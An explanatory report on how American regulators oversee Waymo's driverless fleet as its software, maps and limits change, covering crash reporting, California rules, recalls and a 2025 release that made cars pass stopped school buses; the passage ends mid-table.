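# Oversight of driverless vehicle fleets whose behaviour changes after deployment

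## How a driverless fleet works, changes and keeps records

A driverless fleet is a set of cars or trucks that one company runs on public roads with nobody at the wheel. An automated driving system (ADS), made up of hardware and software, does all the driving under stated conditions. The vehicles record data such as camera images, speed, braking and the path the software chose at each moment. An investigator who has all of this data for a crash may still be unable to say why the vehicle did what it did, or whether the rest of the fleet would have done the same. This is partly because much of the software consists of trained models, which contain few written rules to look up. The fleet also keeps changing, so by the time of the investigation the company may have replaced the software, redrawn the map or closed certain roads to its vehicles.

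### Waymo's fleet in late 2026

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet, is the clear leader in the United States. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reported that it had about 4,000 vehicles on 19 October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) repeated an interim target of 8,000 by the end of 2026 from the same story. Meeting it would mean doubling the fleet in about ten weeks. Waymo says little about where its cars are. In September, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reproduced Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 in the San Francisco area, more than 900 in Los Angeles, more than 500 in Phoenix, and a few dozen each in Denver and San Antonio.

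*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo's service covered 15 American cities by 17 November. Waymo was not running driverless cars on California's freeways and had temporarily restricted freeway driving elsewhere. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses state figures showing that the cars completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or roughly 357,000 a week. Nearly half the miles are driven without a passenger, which matters for oversight as well as profit because nobody is in the car to witness what happens.

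### One drive, from sensors to steering

Suppose a Waymo car comes up behind a delivery van that has stopped in its lane, while a cyclist approaches in the next lane. The car has three kinds of sensor. Lidar measures shapes and distances with laser pulses, cameras detect signs and the colour of traffic lights, and radar tracks speed, even in heavy rain or fog. The car also carries a detailed map, which Waymo treats as one more input, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

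A neural network that Waymo calls the sensor fusion encoder combines the sensor readings over time and outputs objects (van, cyclist, kerb) and their attributes. A slower network, a vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini, uses the camera images to handle rare or odd scenes. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a vehicle on fire ahead, where the lanes may be physically clear but it makes sense to turn round or take another route. Both networks feed a third, the "World Decoder", which predicts what the van and the cyclist will do next and generates trajectories for the car. A separate validation layer checks each proposed trajectory against physical limits, traffic law and the risk of collision. The control software then turns the validated trajectory into steering, acceleration and braking.

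*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) divides a typical ADS into perception, decision and planning, and vehicle control. Waymo's design uses trained networks in both perception and planning. Its validation layer, which enforces fixed limits, is also partly learned. Waymo calls this layer a "hard backstop" but also describes it as AI-based, drawing on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by reward and penalty.

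Conventional safety standards assume that engineers can write complete requirements and then test against them. Aslam and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to do this for a perception model. Engineers can require it to detect pedestrians, but they can't specify pixel by pixel what a pedestrian looks like in every posture and every light. This makes failures harder to explain, because an investigator who finds that the model missed someone can't trace the failure to a particular line of the specification.

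Waymo denies that its system is a black box. It criticises designs in which one network goes straight from pixels to steering commands, and its own networks have the advantage of producing outputs a person can read, such as objects, attributes and road layout. However, the networks also pass each other embeddings, which are long strings of numbers whose meaning is set during training and which people cannot read directly. Waymo presents these as a strength because they carry more information than the readable outputs. For the same reason, the readable outputs may leave out the information that decided what the vehicle did. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes Waymo's design as a hybrid, which seems right.

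### When the car asks for help

The van still has not moved, so the ADS can now send a request to remote assistance, a person elsewhere who gives the car information or advice but does not steer it. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about this work. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), the reply from a maker of driverless trucks, gives the industry's usual definition, in which the person makes a suggestion and the ADS decides whether and how to carry it out safely.

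Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, described the process in more detail in Waymo's reply to the senator. Agents respond to requests from the ADS rather than watching the cars. The ADS sends a request when a situation is ambiguous and more context might help, even if it could proceed confidently without it. An agent with the right certification answers within seconds and is then available for other requests. Requests range from checking whether a cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. Most of the time the ADS resolves the question before the agent answers. It can also reject a suggestion or delay acting on it. McNamara cites a Waymo video in which an agent proposes a path and the car waits because a cyclist is about to ride into that path.

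The agent cannot brake or swerve the car to avoid danger, and signal delays would make such control undesirable. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds from American centres and 250 from those abroad, not counting the agent's reaction time. One tool comes closer to driving. If a car has stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this tool only in training.

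About 70 agents were on duty at any time that month for some 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent, although the letter lists operator-to-vehicle ratios among its trade secrets. Waymo withheld the number of requests per mile, and McNamara argued that the raw count is not material to understanding how the ADS performs. This is hard to accept in full, because if requests doubled the week after a software change, that would be among the first things a regulator should want to know.

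All the companies told Senator Markey that their systems would ignore dangerous advice. His office replied that an investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which looks for the causes of accidents but does not regulate, casts doubt on this claim in Waymo's case. The safety researcher Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that the car and the assistant should be judged together. If so, a log from the car is incomplete without a record of what the assistant saw and sent.

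### How behaviour changes after launch

Waymo describes a set process for updating its cars' software from the fleet's experience. A program called the Critic searches driving logs for poor behaviour. Waymo then generates better alternatives, retrains the driving models on them, tests the result in simulation, and deploys it after it passes the company's safety process. Each update reaches the cars as a release, a dated version of the driving software. Waymo says that without a good Critic the driving software would risk "grading its own homework". But Waymo built the driving software, the simulator and the Critic on the same underlying model, so all three could plausibly miss the same problems.

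Software releases reach a fleet over days or weeks. The best public evidence of this comes from recalls. In American law, a recall is a manufacturer's formal notice and repair of a safety defect, filed with the vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described a release dated 20 August 2025 that it did not deploy broadly until mid-September. The release later needed an urgent repair, which Waymo's Field Safety Committee approved on 30 October and the company deployed between 5 and 17 November. During that period, Waymo cars on the same roads could have been running different software.

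Waymo can change where its cars drive much faster than that. An ADS's operational design domain is the set of conditions it was designed for. Its operating limits are the places, roads, weather and times in which the operator lets it drive, and these can be narrower. Waymo told the regulator that it tightened these limits for 3,791 vehicles in one day, 20 April 2026, using weather controls and map changes (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). The map is therefore partly a way to set the limits.

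Predicting how a car will behave therefore requires knowing its whole configuration at that moment (release, map, operating limits, hardware and remote-assistance procedure), not just the name of the release. Companies change several of these at once. The repair described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) combined new software, which reached the cars between 16 and 29 June, with better advance handling of planned roadworks and wider powers for remote assistants. If the cars did better afterwards, an outsider would struggle to tell which of the three changes was responsible.

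The table lists the main sources of change. Its last column is based on how such systems generally work, not on any published description of Waymo's logs.

| What changes | Who decides | How fast it reaches the fleet | Would one car's log show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Waymo; its Field Safety Committee for urgent repairs | About four weeks for the August 2025 release, 12 days for its repair | Yes, if the log includes the version number, though not what the new version does differently |
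| Map | Waymo, through a mapping system that relies heavily on AI | Continuously; within a day if urgent | The road layout in use, yes; when and why it changed, no |
| Operating limits | Waymo, or a regulator | Within a day | Barely: a car that stays off a road leaves no trace of the reason |
| Remote-assistance procedure | Waymo, which also supervises contractors' staff abroad | As fast as agents retrain; all recertify every six months | The request and the advice, but not the instructions the agent was following |
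| New city | Waymo, within state rules | In stages, from closed-course trials to public rides | The location, yes; whether the cars drive worse there, no |
| Conduct of other road users | Nobody | No roll-out; it can be sudden or take years | Each encounter, but not the trend |

California's Department of Motor Vehicles is a real example of the regulator in the third row. It withdrew freeway access starting on 11 November 2026, as Paoletto reported. Fleets can also expand quickly. Waymo began opening its service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa to the public in early September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In late October it was adding nearly 250 square miles across five areas in one week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). As a fleet expands, it can encounter new junctions even if its software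 has not changed.

Changes in how other road users behave are harder to deal with, because no one at the company approves them. If drivers learn that a Waymo always gives way and start cutting in front of it, the fleet will brake hard more often even though its code hasn't changed. The industry has known about this kind of problem since at least 2023, when SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for Continuous Monitoring and Improvement after Deployment* covered how to analyse both known and unknown variation in a fleet's surroundings.

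### What each kind of record can answer

Raw sensor data, meaning the camera images, lidar points and radar returns, show what was in front of the car. A person can find a cyclist in them even if the software missed it. Aslam and colleagues report that the sensors on one research project's vehicles produce 33.3 gigabytes per kilometre. A fleet with the same equipment, driving the four million miles a week that Waymo reported in February 2026, would produce more than 200 million gigabytes every week. Presumably nobody keeps all of that for long. The design that Aslam and colleagues propose starts recording when an onboard monitor detects a problem, for example when several perception models disagree about an object. This saves a lot of storage, but a monitor that relies on disagreement won't start recording if every model confidently makes the same mistake.

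Intermediate outputs are the objects the system detected, the paths it predicted for them and the plan it chose. An investigator can use them to find which stage failed. For example, if a cyclist is missing from the object list, perception failed. If the cyclist is listed but the predicted path is wrong, the fault lies in prediction. If both are right, the investigator looks next at the planner or the validation layer. Intermediate outputs do not show why the network produced them. The embeddings are relevant to that question, but people cannot read them.

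One way round this is to run the logged data through the software again, perhaps with one factor changed, which engineers call resimulation. Waymo itself explains that in a plain replay the surrounding traffic does exactly what it did before, however the car now behaves. To find out what would have happened if the car had braked a second earlier, engineers have to simulate how the other drivers would have reacted, and the accuracy of the answer depends on how realistic those simulated drivers are.

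The company keeps fleet records on its computers, not in the car. They include which release and map each vehicle had on each day, the history of the operating limits, the databases in which Waymo logs every exchange with a remote assistant, and the results of field monitoring, which is the operator's search of fleet data for signs of a problem. They also include the exposure, which is the number of miles, trips or encounters in which an event could have happened. These records are the only way to tell whether one car's mistake is common across the fleet and how often it occurs.

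The operator keeps the fleet's logs, apart from what reporting rules and investigators extract. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Waymo based on a media report about one car. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) estimated the fleet at 2,000 vehicles. Waymo counted 3,067 that had run the software in question between August and early November. Fleet growth may explain some of the gap, but hardly all of it. The agency knew of a single incident. It judged from its talks with Waymo and the fleet's weekly mileage that there had likely been earlier ones, and Waymo had the logs needed to look for them.

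## What American rules make an operator record and report

No single American agency oversees a driverless fleet as a whole. NHTSA regulates the vehicle and its equipment, investigates possible defects and can force a recall. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, whereas under British and United Nations rules regulators approve vehicles before they go on the road. No federal standard yet covers how an ADS drives. The states decide who may run driverless vehicles on their roads, and they write and enforce traffic law. The NTSB can only investigate and recommend. So if a Waymo runs a red light in Los Angeles, California handles the traffic offence and NHTSA handles any possible defect in the software.

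NHTSA has authority over the software because it classes an automated driving system as "motor vehicle equipment". The law therefore treats faulty code like a faulty brake hose, although Waymo's software, unlike a hose, changes after deployment.

### Which crashes an operator has to report

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes. The agency's older early-warning rules were poorly suited to driverless cars. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, reports under those rules arrived quarterly, did not identify which vehicles had an automated driving system, and covered a death only if a third party had alleged a defect.

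The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It defines a crash as any physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A car can be involved in a crash without touching anything, if its steering or braking contributed to someone else's collision. The company must report a crash if the automated driving system (ADS) was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended, even if the system switched itself off just before impact.

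The company has five calendar days to report a crash in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, a vehicle needs towing, or any vehicle strikes a pedestrian, cyclist or other "vulnerable road user". It has until the 15th of the following month to report less serious crashes, and must report them only if the property damage probably exceeds $1,000, the driverless car was the only vehicle involved, or the driverless car struck another vehicle or object.

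The reporting deadline runs from when the company has notice of the crash. Notice can come from the car, a customer, a lawsuit or a news story, and the company can't delay its report until it has verified the account. If it later learns something materially new about a crash reportable within five days, it must update the report, but only for nine listed fields. These include the damage, the severity of any injury and the car's movement before the crash, but not the software version. A late, incomplete or false report can cost the company up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million.

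### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with no safety operator on board struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had run across the street from behind a double-parked SUV during morning drop-off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) notes that there were other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Waymo reported that the child had minor injuries. The five-day rule applied regardless of how minor the injuries were, because the child was on foot.

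Waymo told NHTSA about the collision the day it happened and filed the required report on 28 January, the last day allowed. NHTSA opened an investigation that day, covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles. The order worked much as NHTSA intended in this case.

Before June 2025, Waymo would have had one day to file. NHTSA justifies the longer deadline by saying that its own follow-up often did not begin for several days, and that most companies call immediately about noteworthy crashes anyway. Waymo did so here, which supports NHTSA's argument. The call was voluntary, though. A company has a strong reason to call about a child struck near a school, because the crash will probably be on the news by evening, but much less reason to call about a crash that only looks important after several more like it.

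NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. It also expects to examine how Waymo intends the ADS to behave around schools, whether the ADS keeps to posted speed limits, and what the car did after the impact. The Miami Herald quotes Waymo as saying that the car braked hard, significantly reducing the speed and severity of the impact.

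Even if Waymo is right about this, the car could still have been going too fast. Logs of speed and braking can show how well it reacted once the child appeared, but not whether it should already have been driving more slowly on a street full of children. To judge that, NHTSA needs to know what Waymo designed the system to do near schools, which is not part of a crash report.

### What crash reports leave out

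NHTSA publishes most of what companies send it, but a company may claim three items as confidential: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain, and the narrative. The company has to support each claim, and NHTSA can refuse it. These are the three items an outside researcher would most want. Without the version, nobody outside the company and NHTSA can link a crash to a release, and without the narrative it is hard to tell one type of crash from another. NHTSA sees all three items, but confidentiality keeps them from everyone else, including the cities where the cars drive.

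More seriously, the order applies only to crashes. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) describes continuing reports of Waymo's cars illegally passing stopped school buses. The order requires no report if a car does this while children are crossing but hits nobody, or if a car blocks a fire engine without touching it. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA told companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026).

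NHTSA can act on events like these, but only if it learns of them. It states in the order that it will consider incidents without a crash, and it can demand answers from a company, as it did in an information request to Waymo about school buses.

The order also does not require companies to report how many miles their fleets drive, so crash rates can't be calculated from the reports alone. Crash counts are hard to compare over time too, because the 2025 amendment removed the requirement to report many minor crashes. If another driver tapped a stationary Waymo and did $600 of damage, Waymo had to report the crash in May 2025 but not in July. Its monthly reports may therefore show fewer crashes over that summer even if its driving did not improve.

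The amendment also ended a requirement for companies to confirm each month that they had nothing to report. NHTSA estimates that the amendment cut the time companies spend on the reports from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208, partly by ending duplicate reports of the same crash.

NHTSA has not replaced this version. It lists amendments to the order in 2021, 2023 and 2025, and the order runs until April 2028. A separate approval from the White House budget office, which federal agencies need before they can collect information from the public, came up for renewal in 2026. The previous approval dated from March 2023, and NHTSA asked for three more years. Consumer Reports (2026) filed comments on the request on 4 May.

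### Data from the seconds before a crash

An event data recorder is a small memory device, usually part of the airbag system, that saves a few seconds of data when a crash triggers it. Most new cars have one. Federal rules do not require it, but they specify what a recorder must save if the manufacturer fits one. The required data include speed, accelerator position and whether the brake was on, recorded twice a second for the five seconds before impact. They also include the change in speed during the crash, whether the driver's seat belt was fastened and when the airbags deployed. In December 2024 NHTSA adopted a rule extending the pre-crash record to 20 seconds, with ten readings a second, for future vehicles.

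Regulators designed these recorders for cars with human drivers. If a driverless car hits a pedestrian, the recorder can show that the brakes came on a second and a half before the impact, but not whether the ADS had detected the pedestrian by then. The required data include no camera images, detected objects or planned path.

California goes much further. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, which governs commercial fleets, requires every car to have a separate recorder for its automated driving system (ADS). The recorder must save sensor data for all the functions the ADS controls, starting at least 30 seconds before a collision, and store it in a read-only format. The company must keep the data for three years.

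After a collision, the department can also ask for the acceleration, braking and steering commands that the ADS issued, plots of the car's distance from objects in its path, and camera footage showing which objects the software was tracking. An investigator could use these records to check whether the software had detected a pedestrian, which is an improvement on the federal recorder. The records would not show why the software chose one path over another.

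The recorder requirement also applies only to collisions, so a car that passes a school bus without hitting anything does not have to save any data. The requirement sets no minimum for what the car must save after the impact, although NHTSA is examining that period in the Santa Monica case. It also does not cover bad advice that a remote assistant gave the car a minute before the crash, because it covers only the 30 seconds before the crash.

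### California regulates where the cars drive more closely than their software

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted its current rules on 28 April 2026, as announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Some took effect immediately and others later. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* records a first round of public comment from April to June 2025 and two rounds on revised text, the last closing in February 2026.

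A company must test for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and then 50,000 miles without one before it can apply for a commercial permit. For heavy vehicles, each stage is 500,000 miles. The company also needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* sets the standard as no "unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury, and lists artificial intelligence safety among the subjects the safety case must cover.

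The company submits a description of its safety case, which may leave out some of the argument and evidence, and the required outline of the system's design has to cover only its "non-proprietary aspects". The DMV can bring in outside experts and ask for more information, and the review's effectiveness will depend on how often it does so.

Once a company has its permit, it needs fresh approval before making any of these changes:

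- driving in a new area or on a new type of road
- operating on different days or at different hours
- raising the maximum speed by more than 15 mph
- removing a restriction, such as one on driving in fog
- adding a new make or model of vehicle
- moving to a different level of automation

For each of these changes, a company must submit an updated description of its safety case, and most companies must also drive another 25,000 test miles. The list does not include new software releases.

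California requires Waymo to certify that it will update its software at least once a year, or as often as safety requires, and keep its maps current, but does not require approval for each change. Waymo could change how all its cars in the state behave at junctions without permission, as long as they kept to the same roads, hours and other approved conditions.

A good reason not to require approval for every release is that it would delay fixes. The DMV has 30 business days just to say whether an application is complete, and such a wait would have kept Waymo's faulty August 2025 release on the road for longer.

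The state could require companies to report software updates without requiring them to get permission first. Waymo could tell the DMV which release went to which cars, and on what date, while the update was going out. Companies must already list each vehicle's software version when they apply to test. It seems odd that commercial fleets, which are much larger and carry paying passengers, have no similar routine duty.

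### What California learns once the cars are in service

California requires companies to send the DMV a full copy of each federal crash report for a collision in the state. If NHTSA rescinds the order requiring these reports, companies must keep reporting to California under the order's June 2025 version.

They must also file quarterly reports on miles driven, system failures and "immobilizations". The DMV can use the mileage to calculate rates. An immobilization is a stop in an active traffic lane after which someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely. If a car blocks a lane for ten minutes and then drives itself away after advice from remote assistance, the stop apparently does not count.

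The California DMV presents hard braking as one of its new safety measures. Applicants for a commercial permit must report the past year's hard-braking events, but Article 3.8 does not routinely require reports once the permit is in force. This is unfortunate, because a rise in hard braking can reveal something about other drivers. The new measures replace reports of disengagements, in which the automated system stops driving and a person takes over. The DMV never required disengagement reports from commercial fleets.

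Since 1 July 2026, police have also been able to issue a Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance when they see a driverless car break traffic law. There is no driver to receive a ticket, so the officer leaves the notice in the car with its registration papers, hands it to a company representative at the scene, or sends it to the company. The officer must state the alleged violation, the date, time and place, the licence plate, and that the automated system was engaged.

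The company then has 72 hours to pass the notice to the DMV, or 24 if the officer marks the incident as dangerous. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) warns that a company may lose its permit or face restrictions if it fails to do so. The DMV reviews each incident and decides what the company must fix, if anything. Article 3.8 sets no fine for the violation itself.

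These notices should help reveal the problem that federal crash reporting misses, since they do not require a collision. But a police officer has to see the violation and decide to write it up. If notices double in a month, the cars may be driving worse, or a police department may have told its officers to start using the form. The officer also does not have to record the software version, and probably has no way to know it.

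The DMV's most useful power is probably its right to demand information from companies. After a collision, a traffic violation or even a credible report on social media, it can require a company to identify every incident of the same type. It can also ask for contributing factors, video, the software version on each car, and what the company has done to prevent a repeat. A company that doesn't respond risks losing its permit. The DMV can therefore investigate a whole fleet after one car's mistake, using the company's own logs. However, it relies on the company to search those logs, and it has to know what to ask about.

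If the answers are bad enough, the DMV can reduce the size of the fleet, its hours or the roads it uses, or require the company to put people back in the cars. When it finds an "imminent hazard", it can impose restrictions immediately. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reports that it did so with Waymo's freeway driving in November 2026. Local emergency officials have a narrower power to declare an area off limits, after which the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it.

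### Texas and the federal proposals

Since May 2026, companies have needed authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles to run driverless vehicles commercially in the state. Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025, introduced this requirement; Texas previously required no state permit. A company must certify, among other things, that its vehicles have a recording device, can obey traffic law and can come to a safe stop if the system fails. It must also give emergency services a plan for dealing with the vehicles. The state can suspend or restrict the authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public. Texas relies more on the company's own certification than California does, and does not require a safety case.

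The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a bill in Congress, would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case for an automated driving system. This would apply a requirement like California's nationwide, although its value would depend on whether manufacturers had to revise the safety case as the software changed.

Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the administration was developing safety requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road. NHTSA also plans to consult the public on repeatable tests for ADSs and on ways to track their safety in use. Tracking may well be more useful for a fleet that updates every few weeks, because a test result applies only to the release that was tested.

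### Recalling software that the fleet had already replaced

A manufacturer must repair recalled cars free of charge. With a conventional car, the manufacturer first notifies NHTSA, then writes to the owners, who bring their cars to a dealer. The repairs can take years. Waymo owns its cars and can update them remotely, so it can finish the repair before it notifies NHTSA.

The clearest example is Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), which concerns cars that drove into gates, chains and similar barriers. NHTSA opened an investigation on 13 May 2024 and soon asked Waymo about seven such collisions. Waymo later told it about nine more. None of the 16 injured anyone. Waymo said it had already identified the problem and was working on updates when the investigation began. It counts a software release dated 7 November 2024 as the repair, and the whole fleet had that release by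 26 December.

Waymo's Safety Board did not decide on a recall until 1 May 2025, and Waymo filed the report on 12 May. The recall covered 1,212 vehicles that had run software older than the November release. All of them had stopped running the old software more than four months before the board's decision, so the recall repaired nothing. Waymo said it was acting "to fulfill relevant regulatory reporting obligations".

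NHTSA's reply, *Software May Cause Vehicle to Hit Roadway Barrier* (2025), shows how awkwardly the recall process fits a company that owns all its cars. It notes that Waymo had updated the software "free of charge", although there were no outside owners to charge. It also includes the usual reminders that a manufacturer may not sell defective equipment until it has repaired it, and must send copies of its notices to dealers and owners, though Waymo had no dealers or outside owners to notify.

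It is better to repair the cars before doing the paperwork. The recall also put useful facts on the public record, including the date of the repaired release, the number of vehicles and the history of the collisions. But it did not explain the defect. Waymo attributed the collisions either to how the system detected the barriers or to how it responded to them, which covers almost every part of the driving software. Waymo entered "NR", meaning "not reported", in the field for the cause.

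The report also doesn't show whether the repair worked. Waymo wrote that the new release "significantly reduced the likelihood" of these collisions, not that it had ended them. The last of the 16 collisions happened on 11 December 2024, while Waymo was still rolling out the release to its fleet. Waymo did not state which version that car was running, so the collision could be either further evidence of the original defect or a failure of the repair.

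California's DMV can immediately suspend vehicles that are subject to an open recall of their automated driving system. If the company has already updated every car when it files the recall, the DMV may have no open recall to act on. This is reasonable if the repair works, but the DMV has to find out for itself whether it does.

### Each rule and the question it leaves open

| Rule | What it captures | What it leaves unanswered |
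|---|---|---|
| Standing General Order | Crashes above set thresholds, within five days or by the middle of the next month | How often do the cars do something dangerous without a crash? |
| Federal event data recorder rules | Speed, accelerator and brake use for five seconds before an impact, if the car has a recorder | What had the ADS detected, and why did it act as it did? |
| California's collision recorder | Sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision | Why did the ADS choose that path, and what did the car do after the impact? |
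| California's permits | A description of the safety case, and changes to roads, areas, speeds and hours | Does the current release drive differently from the one the DMV reviewed? |
| California's quarterly reports | Miles, system failures and cars that someone had to retrieve or drive away | Are the cars braking hard or asking for remote assistance more often? |
| Notices of noncompliance | Traffic violations that a police officer sees and writes up | How many violations did no officer see, and did they start with a particular release? |
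| California's information requests | Incidents of a type the DMV asks about, with software versions | Which problems does the DMV not yet know to ask about? |
| Texas's authorisation law | The company's certifications and its plan for emergency services | Are the certifications still true after an update? |
| Federal recall law | The defective version, the number of vehicles and the repair | What caused the defect, and does the current release still have it? |

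## The 2025 software release that made cars pass stopped school buses

Waymo's recall of December 2025 is more informative than the one about gates and chains, because the company explained how the defect arose. It told NHTSA that some of its cars had stopped, or begun to stop, for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, and had then driven on too early. A stop arm is a hinged stop sign that swings out from the side of the bus while children get on or off. In Texas, other drivers must stop and wait until the bus moves again, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*.

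### How an old feature and a new prediction method combined

Waymo designs its cars not to hold up what it calls priority vehicles, which include city buses and school buses. This is sensible, since a driverless car that blocks a city bus delays everyone on board. The feature had been in the software for some time.

Whether a car is in the way depends on what the other vehicle is about to do. A car in front of a bus that is waiting at a stop blocks nothing, but if the bus is about to pull out, the car should move. The feature therefore relies on the software's predictions about other road users, and the release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software made them. On Waymo's account, an encounter then went roughly like this:

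1. The car detects the school bus and stops, or starts to slow down.
2. The new method predicts what the bus and the vehicles around it intend to do.
3. In some encounters, the software calculates from these predictions that the car is blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.
4. The older feature calls for the car to move out of the way.
5. The software ranks moving out of the way above staying stopped, so the car drives on while the stop arm is still out.

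Waymo does not explain what the new method got wrong in step 2. Presumably, it sometimes predicted that the bus was about to pull away while children were still boarding.

Waymo says the problem appeared only with the August release, but the repair suggests that part of the fault was older. Waymo changed the software so that it no longer prioritises getting out of the way over staying put for a school bus with its signals on. Waymo does not mention withdrawing the new prediction method. So the bad priority was probably there before August and did little harm because the old predictions rarely triggered it. The behaviour may have combined an old defect that Waymo had missed with a new one that slipped through validation, which Koopman raises as alternative explanations in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*.

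The new prediction method may even have been better overall. The engineers working on it could have seen more accurate forecasts, while those responsible for the priority-vehicle feature saw no change to their code.

It is unclear why Waymo's validation layer didn't prevent this. The layer is supposed to catch paths that break traffic law, and passing a stopped school bus is a clear offence. Waymo's recall report doesn't mention the layer. It may have had no rule about school buses, or it may have made the same exception for priority vehicles.

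### Why testing could have missed it

Waymo does not describe the tests it ran on the August release, but a careful company could easily have missed the problem. Engineers commonly score a prediction model by running recorded drives through it and comparing its forecasts with what other road users then did. Suppose the new method was better at predicting cyclists and lane changes but slightly worse at predicting stopped school buses. The model's average score would still have gone up, because school buses are a tiny share of traffic. The error would also have looked minor, such as a bus leaving twenty seconds later than predicted. It becomes dangerous only when the car acts on it, which a test of predictions alone does not cover.

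Tests of the priority-vehicle feature might not have revealed the problem either. If Waymo ran them with stored predictions from the previous release, the feature would have behaved as it always had.

The usual precaution is change-impact analysis, in which engineers find the other parts of a system that use the changed part's output and retest those too. This works well when there are few such parts. But almost everything a driverless car does depends on predicting other road users, so the analysis would identify most of the driving software, and the company would then have to choose which tests to run.

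*Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues, 2026) tests one way of choosing. The researchers simulated two driver-assistance functions, one that keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead and one that keeps the car in its lane, using seven vehicle models and 22 driving scenarios. The full set of 224 tests took about 59 hours, and the original software passed every one. They then applied five updates, one at a time.

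The researchers' shortcut used the margin by which the original software had passed each test, such as how far beyond the 20-metre minimum gap the car stayed. If all seven vehicles had similar margins in a scenario, the researchers retested only the one with the smallest margin and assumed the other six would give the same result. At its most aggressive setting, the shortcut saved 26% to 30% of the testing time. It missed none of the failing tests for one update and 4% to 18% of them for three others.

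The remaining update shortened how far ahead the lane-keeping controller planned, from 30 steps to seven. It caused 25 of the 91 lane-keeping tests to fail, and the shortcut missed 17 of those failures (68%). Margins measured on the old software were a poor guide to failures once the controller planned fewer steps ahead.

The August release may have posed a similar difficulty. Under the old software, a car waiting for a school bus would have looked very safe because it was standing still. Engineers who ranked tests by how close the old software came to failing would probably have put the school bus test near the bottom.

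Waymo's problem was harder than the one in the experiment. Several of the simulated updates were crude, such as limiting the brakes to 10% of their force. Bombarda and colleagues also report failures only in tests of the function they had changed. They don't show whether a change to lane keeping could impair distance keeping, which would be closer to what happened at Waymo.

To catch the school bus problem, Waymo needed to run the complete August release in a simulation where the car's actions affected what happened next. The simulated bus had to stay at its stop for a realistic time, because the failure came after the car had stopped and a shorter test would have missed it. Moving before the stop arm went in had to count as a failure, even if the car hit nobody. The scenarios also had to place the bus ahead, oncoming or across a junction, and sometimes include a city bus waiting behind.

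Waymo would also have needed many tests to catch the mistake, because the cars made it only sometimes. Suppose the true rate was one failure in 1,000 encounters. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent tests is then 0.999 to the power *n*, which is 61% for 500 tests and about 5% for 3,000. Running 3,000 tests is practical in simulation, but they can reveal the mistake only if the simulated scenarios include school buses.

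The engineers could also have run the old and new releases through the same encounters. They would then have noticed if the new release left more stops early, without having to guess in advance which features might interact.

### From the first known event to the recall

The chronology Waymo gave NHTSA lists the company's own decisions and mentions 12 citations, which Waymo dates between 25 September and 14 November. It leaves out the Atlanta video, the federal inquiry and the letters from the Austin school district. The table combines Waymo's chronology with these omitted events.

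| Date in 2025 | Inside Waymo | Outside Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| 19–20 August | The release carries the date 20 August | Austin's school year begins on 19 August |
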